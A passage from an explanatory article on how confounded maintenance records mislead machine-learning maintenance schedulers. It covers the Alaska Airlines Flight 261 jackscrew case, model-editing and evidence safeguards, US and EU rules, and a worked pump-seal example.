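The top row is the corrosive-duty pumps. The formula gives 17, but a few more are prudent because the formula is rough for small groups. A trial can therefore detect a severe masked risk easily. Detecting a doubling of risk is much harder and takes nearly 70 failures, however rare the failure is. No operator could run that trial if each failure could kill someone, which is Resnikoff's argument again.

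A trial that is too small can do harm by seeming reassuring. With 100 machines per group, it would miss a doubling from 4% to 8% almost four times in five. The operator should therefore decide before the trial how large an increase would be acceptable, and afterwards compare that limit with the largest increase compatible with the results.

A trial that measures wear instead of failures needs far fewer machines. If the longer interval raises average wear by one standard deviation (the typical spread between machines on the same interval), about 17 machines per group are enough to detect the increase. The engineer still has to know how wear relates to failure.

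Vanderschueren and colleagues say that randomising maintenance could be unethical for equipment such as hospital life support. They add that very infrequent maintenance might break a provider's promise of a minimum level of service. An operator can reduce both problems by testing only maintenance intervals that engineers already consider tolerable, and by stopping the test when wear passes a set limit.

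A staggered trial suits a company that already intends to change the maintenance interval on all its production lines. The company switches the lines in random order and, at each date, compares those that have switched with those still waiting. This separates the effect of the new interval from the effects of the season or a new batch of parts, and the company can halt the rollout if early lines do badly.

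Machines on one line share a crew, a power supply and often a supplier, so their failures are not independent. With 50 machines per line and a correlation of only 0.02 between machines on the same line, a trial that assigns whole lines needs about twice as many machines as one that assigns machines individually, or about 1,100 per group to detect a rise in failures from 4% to 8%. A staggered trial must also allow time for wear to cause harm. If another line switches every three months and the new interval adds a year between seal changes, the last line will switch before the first has shown any harm. Technicians may also watch the machines on the longer interval more closely, and that extra attention will end with the trial.

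### Missed services and parts shortages

Sometimes an unplanned delay in maintenance can partly substitute for a trial, and researchers call this a *natural experiment*. If a supplier's strike stops deliveries of seals for three months, every pump due for a new seal in that period gets it late, whatever the pump's condition. An analyst can compare those pumps with similar ones that were due just before the strike.

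How much a late service reveals about the risk of delay depends on why it was late. If the plant had only a few seals left and gave them to the worst pumps, the pumps serviced late were healthier than average, and the delay will look safer than it was. A shortage can also coincide with an industry-wide surge in demand, in which case every machine serviced late was also overworked. Missed services have the same problem. A technician may skip a machine because it seems fine, which makes skipping look safe, or because production was too busy to stop it, which makes skipping look dangerous because the machine was also working harder.

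An analyst can compare pre-shortage vibration or wear in machines serviced late and those serviced on time, and ask the crew how it shared out the remaining parts. The analyst can also use failures in a component that the missed service doesn't touch as a negative control.

Natural experiments are usually small. If a shortage delays new seals for 60 pumps by three months, and the delay doubles the pumps' failure rate from 4% to 8% a year, the expected number of failures in those three months rises from 0.6 to 1.2, which is too small a difference to detect. The crew can learn far more by measuring the 60 old seals when they replace them. Even then, the results apply only to a delay of three months.

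### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to Seattle crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, lists the extension of maintenance intervals among the safety issues in its report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). Its letter to the Federal Aviation Administration, *Safety Recommendation* (2003), gives the history of those extensions. People made all the decisions to extend the intervals, without AI.

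The part that failed was the *jackscrew*, a long threaded rod that turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser helps hold the nose at the right angle. Without enough grease, the nut's threads wear away. On Flight 261 they sheared off completely, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch. The design had no backup if the threads failed.

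Crews' two defences were greasing the jackscrew regularly and measuring its *end play*, the movement between screw and nut, which grows as the threads wear. The airline extended the intervals for both.

| Year | Greasing interval | End-play check interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | 500 flight hours | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 flight hours | 26 months (about 6,400 flight hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 flight hours | 26 months |
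| 1994 | 1,600 flight hours | 26 months |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 flight hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 flight hours) |

The extensions reinforced each other. In 1987, one missed greasing would have left the old grease in place for 1,000 hours. By 1996, a missed greasing would have left it there for about 5,100 hours, and it would have been longer before anyone measured the damage. After the switch from flight hours to months, the number of flight hours in each interval also grew whenever the airline flew its aircraft more.

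Soon after the crash, the airline attributed its long greasing interval to "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). Investigators could not establish what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for the greasing extensions of 1988, 1991 and 1994. For the 1996 extension, the airline cited the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. The people who set that figure did not consider the original designers' specification of 300 to 350 hours, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change.

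The airline based the longer end-play interval on maintenance histories from five aircraft. It used them to extend a whole package of checks at once, without considering the end-play check separately. The histories revealed trouble with two other tasks, greasing some wing doors and greasing the elevator hinges, and the airline shortened those intervals. The analysis could therefore catch problems that had already appeared in the records. The jackscrew had no significant maintenance history, and the NTSB concludes that the airline and the FAA apparently considered this enough reason to check it less often.

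Five clean histories are compatible with a 45% chance of trouble per aircraft. They also came from aircraft on the old schedule, so they reflected risk under that schedule. The NTSB wrote in its letter that a lack of maintenance history should not generally justify a longer interval for a critical task. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that, at the hearing where the board adopted its findings, it also criticised the regulator for repeatedly allowing the extensions without good reason.

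Better evidence was available from the aircraft that later crashed. In September 1997, mechanics recorded its end play as 0.040 and 0.033 inches. The limit was 0.040, and the aircraft stayed in service. At the expected wear rate of about 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours, even the lower reading left only 7,000 hours before the limit, but the next check was not due for about 9,550 hours. The two readings also differed by 7,000 hours of expected wear, so the measurement was too uncertain to justify waiting that long.

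The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 more hours before the crash. The NTSB calculates that the threads start to give way when end play reaches about 0.093 inches, so the nut must have worn at roughly six times the expected rate or faster. If the airline had kept to the manufacturer's limit of 7,000 or 7,200 hours between checks, it would have checked the nut at least 1,800 hours before the accident. If the wear was steady, end play would by then have been about 0.08 inches, twice the maximum allowed.

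The long greasing interval was probably not enough to cause the crash by itself. The NTSB says the probable cause was excessive wear from insufficient lubrication, and faults the longer interval for making a missed or poor greasing more dangerous. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. The access holes were so small that a mechanic's hand blocked the view, and one technician usually did the job and signed it off alone. A model trained on the work orders would have counted every signature as a proper greasing.

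Fleet inspections after the crash found two more aircraft with severely worn nuts, both from Alaska Airlines, according to the trade magazine AVM. Many other airlines greased their jackscrews more often. This rough natural experiment fits the view that Alaska's long interval between greasings did harm, but its mechanics may also have greased the jackscrews less thoroughly, and two aircraft are too few to separate the explanations.

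The FAA then required greasing every 650 flight hours and an end-play check every 2,000 flight hours. The NTSB doubted that even 2,000 was short enough. Grit in a jackscrew at Hawaiian Airlines had worn the nut at 0.015 inches per 1,000 hours, 15 times the expected rate. A nut just inside the limit and wearing that fast would have about 0.07 inches of end play by the next check. If mechanics missed that check, it would have about 0.10 inches by the one after, past the point where the threads give way. The NTSB therefore asked for an interval that leaves at least two chances to find the wear before it becomes catastrophic, with allowance for measurement error and for faster wear than anyone has seen.

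## Safeguards for operators

Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval between its end-play checks based on five clean histories recorded under the old schedule. A company that lets a machine-learning system propose such changes can guard against the same mistake when recording maintenance, building the model and deciding what to change.

### Recording who ordered the work and why

A typical work order lists a job and a date. To work out what the job achieved, an analyst also needs to know who ordered it, why, and what condition the part was in. In the factory with rough machines, a single tick-box for roughness would have let an analyst find that extra service, which appeared harmful, actually halves failures. Technicians should record the reason for a job before they know how the machine fares, since a later breakdown could change how they remember that reason.

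The main burden of recording the reason for each work order is time. At two minutes per order, a plant with 10,000 orders a year spends about 330 hours on it. Choosing from a short list of reasons, such as "due date", "sensor reading" and "noise", is quicker than writing free text, but the list omits any reason its designer didn't think of.

A technique from medicine could help find the missing reasons. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) studied mechanical ventilation in intensive care in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*. In three hospital databases, ventilation appeared to raise patients' death rate, even after adjustment for age, sex, vital signs and a standard severity score. Specialists would strongly reject that conclusion, so Plečko and colleagues treat it as a near-certain sign that the databases lack something doctors act on.

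Few doctors could list from memory every unrecorded cause of their treatment decisions. Plečko and colleagues instead propose showing a doctor two patients, one ventilated and one not, and asking why the decisions differed. The two should match on their recorded features or on their estimated chance of treatment. Failing that, the ventilated patient should look healthier on every recorded measure. The recorded data then can't explain the choice, so the doctor has to name something else. This works because a factor can influence a decision only if it somehow reaches the person making it.

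In the factory with rough machines, an analyst could pair serviced machines with unserviced ones at random. The serviced machine would be rough and the unserviced one smooth in 64% of the pairs, and the reverse would be true in only 4%. A technician who looked at 20 pairs would probably mention roughness about a dozen times.

Plečko and colleagues have tested the idea only on partly simulated data, using clinical notes as a substitute for what doctors know. A real technician may have forgotten why a machine got the care it did, or may give a tidier reason than the true one. The comparison also requires similar machines that got different care, so it can uncover confounding by indication but not a masked risk like that of the corrosive-duty pumps, which all got the same care.

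Crews should also measure each part they remove, before they clean or adjust it, to find out how much life it had left. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection procedure *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026) warns of "preconditioning", which means altering a device before or during a test in a way that makes it pass. A crew that works a stiff valve back and forth before timing it will record a good result and lose the evidence that the valve was sticking. Measuring lengthens every job, and it won't help with parts that fail without visible wear.

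### Comparing the model with engineering knowledge

Before seeing a model's results, engineers can write down whether each input should raise or lower the failure rate if all machines got the same maintenance. More grit, heat or load should raise it. An input that should raise the failure rate but lowers the model's predicted risk may be a masked risk. The comparison is easiest with an additive model, which gives each input its own risk curve, like the one Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records.

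In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) measured how much several conditions that should raise the risk of death appeared to lower it in those records. With the other recorded risk factors held equal, the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, asthma would lower the predicted risk to about 8.9%, and chest pain would lower it to below 8%. The effects hardly depended on the type of model, so a developer could not have removed them by switching algorithms.

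Lengerich and colleagues also built two automatic tests for numerical features such as blood values. They reasoned that a sudden change in risk may show where treatment begins, because untreated risk usually changes smoothly and doctors tend to start treatment at round numbers.

The test for jumps replaces each step in a feature's risk curve with a straight line between the neighbouring points, then compares how well the two versions fit the recorded deaths. If the stepped version fits clearly better, the jump is probably real. The test for reversals checks the curve's slope at each point and flags places where a rise turns into a fall. It ignores valleys because they usually mark a healthy range, such as normal body temperature. Both tests repeat the analysis on resampled data to show how certain the result is.

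The tests found several humps in records from one hospital's intensive care units. High blood sodium is dangerous, but patients with levels above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145. The risk began to fall at 150, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. For creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, the risk in the newest data peaked between 3 and 5 and fell sharply above that. Doctors' use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. This matches the explanation well, though Lengerich and colleagues say firm causal conclusions will need prospective studies.

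If a factory serviced every pump whose vibration exceeded 7 millimetres a second, its failure rates would form a hump. They might climb from 2% a year among the pumps that vibrate least to 11% just below the limit, then drop to 4% above it. A model trained on those records would rate a pump vibrating at 8 millimetres a second as safer than one at 6. An engineer who saw the hump would have reason not to relax the limit, and perhaps even to lower it, since the service evidently works.

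Neither test would have caught the asthma error, because asthma is a yes-or-no feature and has no curve that could jump or reverse. The same is true of corrosive duty. Only someone who knows which way the effect should go can spot errors in such features. The tests also miss a risk that crews mask gradually, by taking slightly more care for each extra gram of grit. They can raise false alarms too, because a few odd cases where data is sparse can look like a jump, as Lengerich and colleagues note.

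### Editing or deleting a suspect term

An engineer can change one curve in an additive model and leave the rest alone. Caruana and colleagues suggested either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues built a tool for such edits and tried it on the pneumonia model with a physician. They set the asthma term to zero, which gives asthmatics an average risk, and called this conservative because the true risk may be higher. They also removed a drop in risk after the age of 100, which cut overall accuracy by only 0.0004. In a separate model for sepsis in children, they flattened a dip in risk at temperatures of 103–104°F. The physician feared that the dip reflected treatment and might make feverish children look healthier than they were.

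Setting a term to zero removes a false reassurance but adds no warning. In the pump plant, every pump would then have a predicted risk of about 7%, so the corrosive-duty pumps would still fall below a 10% cut-off and lose their intensive care. To prevent that, an engineer has to enter a realistic figure from a bench test, the manufacturer or another plant.

Other features can carry the same error. If all the corrosive-duty pumps stand in one building, the building number holds the same information as the duty type. Some additive models split a shared signal evenly between highly correlated features, as *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) explains. In the pump plant, corrosive duty goes with 52% lower odds of failure. After an even split, deleting the duty term would leave a building term that still lowers the odds by 31%. If the developer instead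 dropped duty type from the data and retrained the model, the building term would lower the odds by the full 52%.

Other models put nearly all the weight on one feature and little or none on weaker features correlated with it, according to *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020). An engineer could then see that the duty term is close to zero and conclude that the model had learned nothing wrong. It is safer to remove near-copies, such as the building number, before training and keep the feature that engineers understand. Most of the error then collects in one term, where somebody can see and correct it.

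The tool built by Wang and colleagues displays features correlated with the edited cases. It also logs each edit with a time and a comment, lets users undo it, and makes them confirm every change before saving. One of the seven data scientists who tried it still worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". When all seven saw the same odd curve in a loan model, five thought the pattern made sense, but two of those five edited it out anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't rule out harmful edits, so a second engineer should review each edit. The test score is a poor way to judge an edit, because a correct one will often lower it.

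### Withholding advice the records can't support

A developer can train many models of similar accuracy and check whether their predictions agree. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models*, Cavus (2025) trained 22,500 versions of a failure-time model on simulated jet engines. In one of four datasets, five versions scored almost the same, yet for 80% of the test engines, at least one of them gave a failure risk at least 10 percentage points away from the best model's. In another dataset, the top seven versions always differed from the best by less than 5 points.

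Comparing predictions from several models takes little more than computing time, and strong disagreement is a good reason not to act on a prediction. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the prediction is right. Every model trained on the pump plant's records would put the failure risk of the corrosive-duty pumps at about 4%, because they all learn from pumps that received intensive maintenance.

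A more relevant check is to count the comparable machines that have already run with as little care as the system proposes. If there are none, the system should withhold its advice and report that the records can't be used to judge whether that level of care is safe. For corrosive-duty pumps on standard care, the count is zero. Even if 20 had run without a failure, their failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

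An engineer should define comparable groups by whatever damages the machine. If the count includes every pump in the plant, the 800 clean-duty pumps on standard care will make the evidence seem more plentiful than it is. Hidden differences can remain even within a good group, so the estimate should come with a sensitivity bound. In a simulation with a hidden confounder, the method in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) kept treatment risk within its limit only when it accounted for such confounding, but the added caution meant fewer patients recovered.

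Plants with the most uniform schedules will get the least advice from such a system. They can still learn about longer intervals, but they have to try them on a few machines first.

### Different rules for adding and cutting work

Operators can prevent much of the damage from bad advice by setting a stricter rule for reducing maintenance than for increasing it. The system may add work or schedule it earlier on its own, but a reduction goes ahead only if an engineer supplies evidence from outside the failure log, such as wear measurements, a bench test or a trial. Reductions include longer intervals, shorter checklists and cheaper spare parts.

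The rule has a loophole when the crew's hours are fixed. If the system brings ten hours of work forward on one line, the same amount may be postponed on another. The plant should treat those postponements as reductions too. Extra work can also do harm, as with the compressor's yearly overhaul, so it makes sense to let the system schedule inspections and readings freely but cap the jobs that involve opening a machine.

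The optimiser should have no control over certain equipment and rules, including relief valves, alarms, interlocks, guards, lockout and robot stopping distances. Engineers should calculate the test intervals for the devices. This safeguard can fail if the list of protected items is incomplete. The list at Texas City left out the tower's level instrument and alarm, and a list of protective devices would have left out the jackscrew on Alaska Airlines Flight 261. The list should therefore include any part whose failure could kill someone, even if it isn't classed as a protective device. The operator will lose some savings, because some tests really are too frequent.

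When a plant reduces maintenance, it should start with a few units, as in age exploration, and write down in advance what would make it reverse the change. Once the plant is saving money, it is easy to explain away one bad result. For example, a plant might move 20 pumps to a lighter schedule and commit to reversing the change if three of them fail within a year.

| Actual yearly failure rate on the lighter schedule | Chance that three or more fail |
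|---|---|
| 4%, the same as before | 4% |
| 8% | 21% |
| 40% | Over 99% |

This trigger would almost certainly stop a disaster like the one in the pump plant, but it would miss a doubling of failures about four times in five. A second trigger based on measured wear helps detect such increases. After a wider rollout, the plant should compare predicted with actual failures for each kind of machine, since the AUC alone can be misleading.

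When an operator restores the old maintenance interval, the crew also has to do the missed work straight away, because a seal that has run for 5,000 hours is still worn on the day the schedule returns to 2,000 hours.

### Routine approvals and needless work

An engineer who approves maintenance reductions every day may stop reading them closely. Most proposals could well be sound, as most proposals to relax age limits on airline parts would have been, and each good result would make the next check seem less worthwhile. Approval also offers little protection when the engineer has only the model's output to judge by.

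A plant can limit how many maintenance reductions it considers each month and ask engineers to write out the evidence instead of clicking a button. It can also test the process by planting proposals with a known fault, such as putting the corrosive-duty pumps on standard care. If engineers approve four of ten planted proposals, the manager knows that the approvals are unreliable. The software must keep planted proposals from reaching the schedule, and engineers may resent the practice unless they know about it.

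The opposite complaint is that a lopsided rule, which adds tasks freely and rarely removes any, will gradually fill the schedule with jobs that do nothing or cause failures, as happened with airline overhauls. This objection is serious, but funding the evidence is a better answer than relaxing the standard. Each added task can have an expiry date, after which it lapses unless somebody justifies keeping it, and each existing task can have a review date. A yearly budget for trials would let engineers test the most expensive doubtful tasks first, and without one, requiring evidence for reductions comes close to banning them.

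### US process-safety rules

United States law already requires some of these safeguards at plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers processes that hold more than a threshold quantity of listed chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases and liquids. It doesn't apply to most ordinary factory machines.

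Its section on mechanical integrity covers pressure vessels, pipes, pumps, relief devices, emergency shutdown systems, alarms and interlocks. Employers must inspect and test this equipment as often as manufacturers recommend and good engineering practice requires, and "more frequently if determined to be necessary by prior operating experience". This wording is useful because it makes operating experience a reason to test more often but not less often. An employer could still argue that good engineering practice allows a longer interval.

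The employer must record the date of each test, who did it, which item they tested, what they did and what they found. The list doesn't include who chose the interval between tests or why.

The section on *management of change* requires a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating or maintenance procedures, except when a replacement meets the original specification. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The section doesn't mention maintenance intervals, but a new interval in a written procedure would seem to count as a change.

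An operator could follow all of this and still mistake a well-maintained machine for a safe one, because the rule doesn't define what makes a technical basis good enough. A manager might offer a model's forecast of 4% failures, or a few clean histories like those at Alaska Airlines. A company can close this gap by adding a question to its own form about whether any comparable machine has run on the proposed schedule, and what the crew found when they opened it.

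IEC 61511 requires operators to calculate proof-test intervals. They can't base the calculation on a clean accident record, but it still needs a failure rate. If that rate comes from valves overhauled every year, it may be too low for valves that go five years without an overhaul.

### How US nuclear plants change their test intervals

American nuclear plants have a procedure for making tests of safety equipment less frequent. The technical specifications of their licences used to fix most test intervals. A notice in the Federal Register (2009) describes a standard change that moves most time-based intervals into a programme run by the plant. Tests triggered by an event or by the equipment's condition stay outside the programme, as do tests that another programme already controls.

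Plants in the programme must follow *Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (2007) by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. It allows a plant to change how often it does a test, but not how. Acceptable reasons for a change include cost, radiation dose to workers, wear on the equipment and the chance that the test itself causes an error.

The plant first checks whether it has promised the regulator to keep the current interval between tests. Its engineers then estimate the effect of the new interval with a risk model of the whole plant, which calculates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. A single change is allowed to raise that frequency by less than one in a million per year, and all the changes together by less than one in 100,000. The engineers vary important assumptions to see how much the estimate changes. A panel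 from several disciplines then weighs the estimate against test history, operating experience and the manufacturer's advice, and the plant documents the reasons for the decision. After the change, the plant monitors the equipment and periodically reassesses the interval, and failed tests can lead it to test more often again.

Two features of this method would have helped at Alaska Airlines. The limit on the combined effect stops a series of small extensions from adding up unnoticed, as the airline's longer greasing and end-play check intervals did. Before extending an interval a second time, a plant must also have at least three successful tests in a row at the current interval if it is six months or less, or at least two if it is longer.

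Those numbers are small. Three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, and two out of two with 78%, so the risk model and the panel have to provide most of the protection. The requirement mainly ensures that each step is based on some evidence from the current interval and not from an older, safer one.

In its inspection procedure, the NRC also instructs inspectors to consider sampling tests whose frequency a plant has changed and to verify that the frequency is still adequate. For most sites, it allots roughly 200 hours a year to inspecting tests, including those done after maintenance. Few factories have an outside inspector with that much time, or a risk model of the whole plant.

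The industry has resisted more review. The regulator once cited the Byron plant in Illinois for not putting its interval changes through a further change-control process, then withdrew the violation. NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* argues that the extra step would have applied to more than 270 changes across the country, with little if any measurable safety benefit, and that the additional testing would have worn out instruments. NEI represents the plants and so has an interest in the outcome, but its complaint is a fair warning that a second approval can add paperwork without producing more evidence.

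### European rules on machinery and AI

The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. It sets health and safety requirements for manufacturers and others involved in producing machinery, but mostly doesn't cover a factory's later decision to change seals less often.

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which can include the safety components of certain products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

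It also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace-risk policy in Europe, expects that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

A maintenance scheduler may fall outside both sets of rules. Under the new definition, a safety component either fulfils a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails or malfunctions. It fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such dangers. Systems meant solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" don't qualify, and a vendor would probably describe a tool for cutting maintenance costs in those terms.

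The part of the definition about malfunctions might still apply, if a scheduler counts as a component of a product at all. But a scheduler that has learned a masked risk hasn't obviously malfunctioned, because its estimate is correct under current practice.

The AI Act's closest provision requires providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to affect people's health and safety. Confounded maintenance records could fit that description, but a provider would first have to recognise them as a bias, and the duty doesn't cover a scheduler that isn't high-risk. None of these American or European rules directly addresses how good maintenance can hide a danger from a learned system. The nuclear method offers the best practical protection, because it requires the plant to estimate the risk at the new interval before changing anything.

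### One proposed reduction, step by step

The system at the pump plant proposes moving all 200 corrosive-duty pumps to standard care. Crews would then change the seals once a year instead of every three months. At $500 per change, the plant would save $300,000 a year, and the system predicts no extra failures. There would actually be 72 extra failures, which at $20,000 each would cost $1.44 million.

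An engineer starts with the records. Work orders show that a predecessor chose the three-month replacement interval nine years ago after a series of leaks. Crews also measured the last 60 seals they removed. A seal leaks once it has worn by 2.0 mm, and after three months these had worn by 0.45 mm on average and 0.8 mm at worst. If wear is steady, the worst seals would leak in less than eight months.

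The engineer then checks the model and finds that it associates corrosive duty with fewer failures. Corrosive duty should cause more failures, so the engineer rejects the model's estimate for these pumps. Deleting the duty term wouldn't help, because the model would then give these pumps an average prediction of about 7%. No corrosive-duty pump has ever been on standard care, so the system withdraws its advice and reports that their failure risk under standard care can't be estimated from the records.

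The wear measurements support a smaller change to the interval, from three months to four. The engineer keeps the leak detectors and shutoff valves on their own test schedule and excludes 12 pumps beside a walkway from the change, because a leak there could burn someone. The plant treats the new interval as a managed change. The change form lists the wear measurements as the technical basis, and a second engineer has to approve the change.

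The trial starts with ten pumps. The engineer asks the technicians which pump they would least like to leave for an extra month without maintenance, and includes it in the ten. The plant agrees in writing to end the trial if any pump leaks or any seal has more than 1.3 mm of wear.

After four months, nine of the seals have lost between 0.5 and 1.0 mm. The seal on the pump that the technicians named has lost 1.5 mm, although its previous seal had lost only 0.8 mm in three months. The trial stops, and the crew replaces all ten seals at once. This pump handles hotter liquid than most, and the plant's data had no column for temperature. A survey finds 23 more like it among the 188 pumps eligible for the change. If the engineer had picked the ten pumps at random, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of missing all 24 hot ones.

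The plant adds temperature to its records and keeps changing the seals on the hot pumps every three months. In a new trial on 20 of the other pumps, wear stays within the limit, so the plant moves all 164 of the other pumps to four months, one line at a time. This saves 164 seal changes, or $82,000, a year. The plant borrows the nuclear rule for short intervals and won't consider five months until it has had three good rounds of measurements at four.
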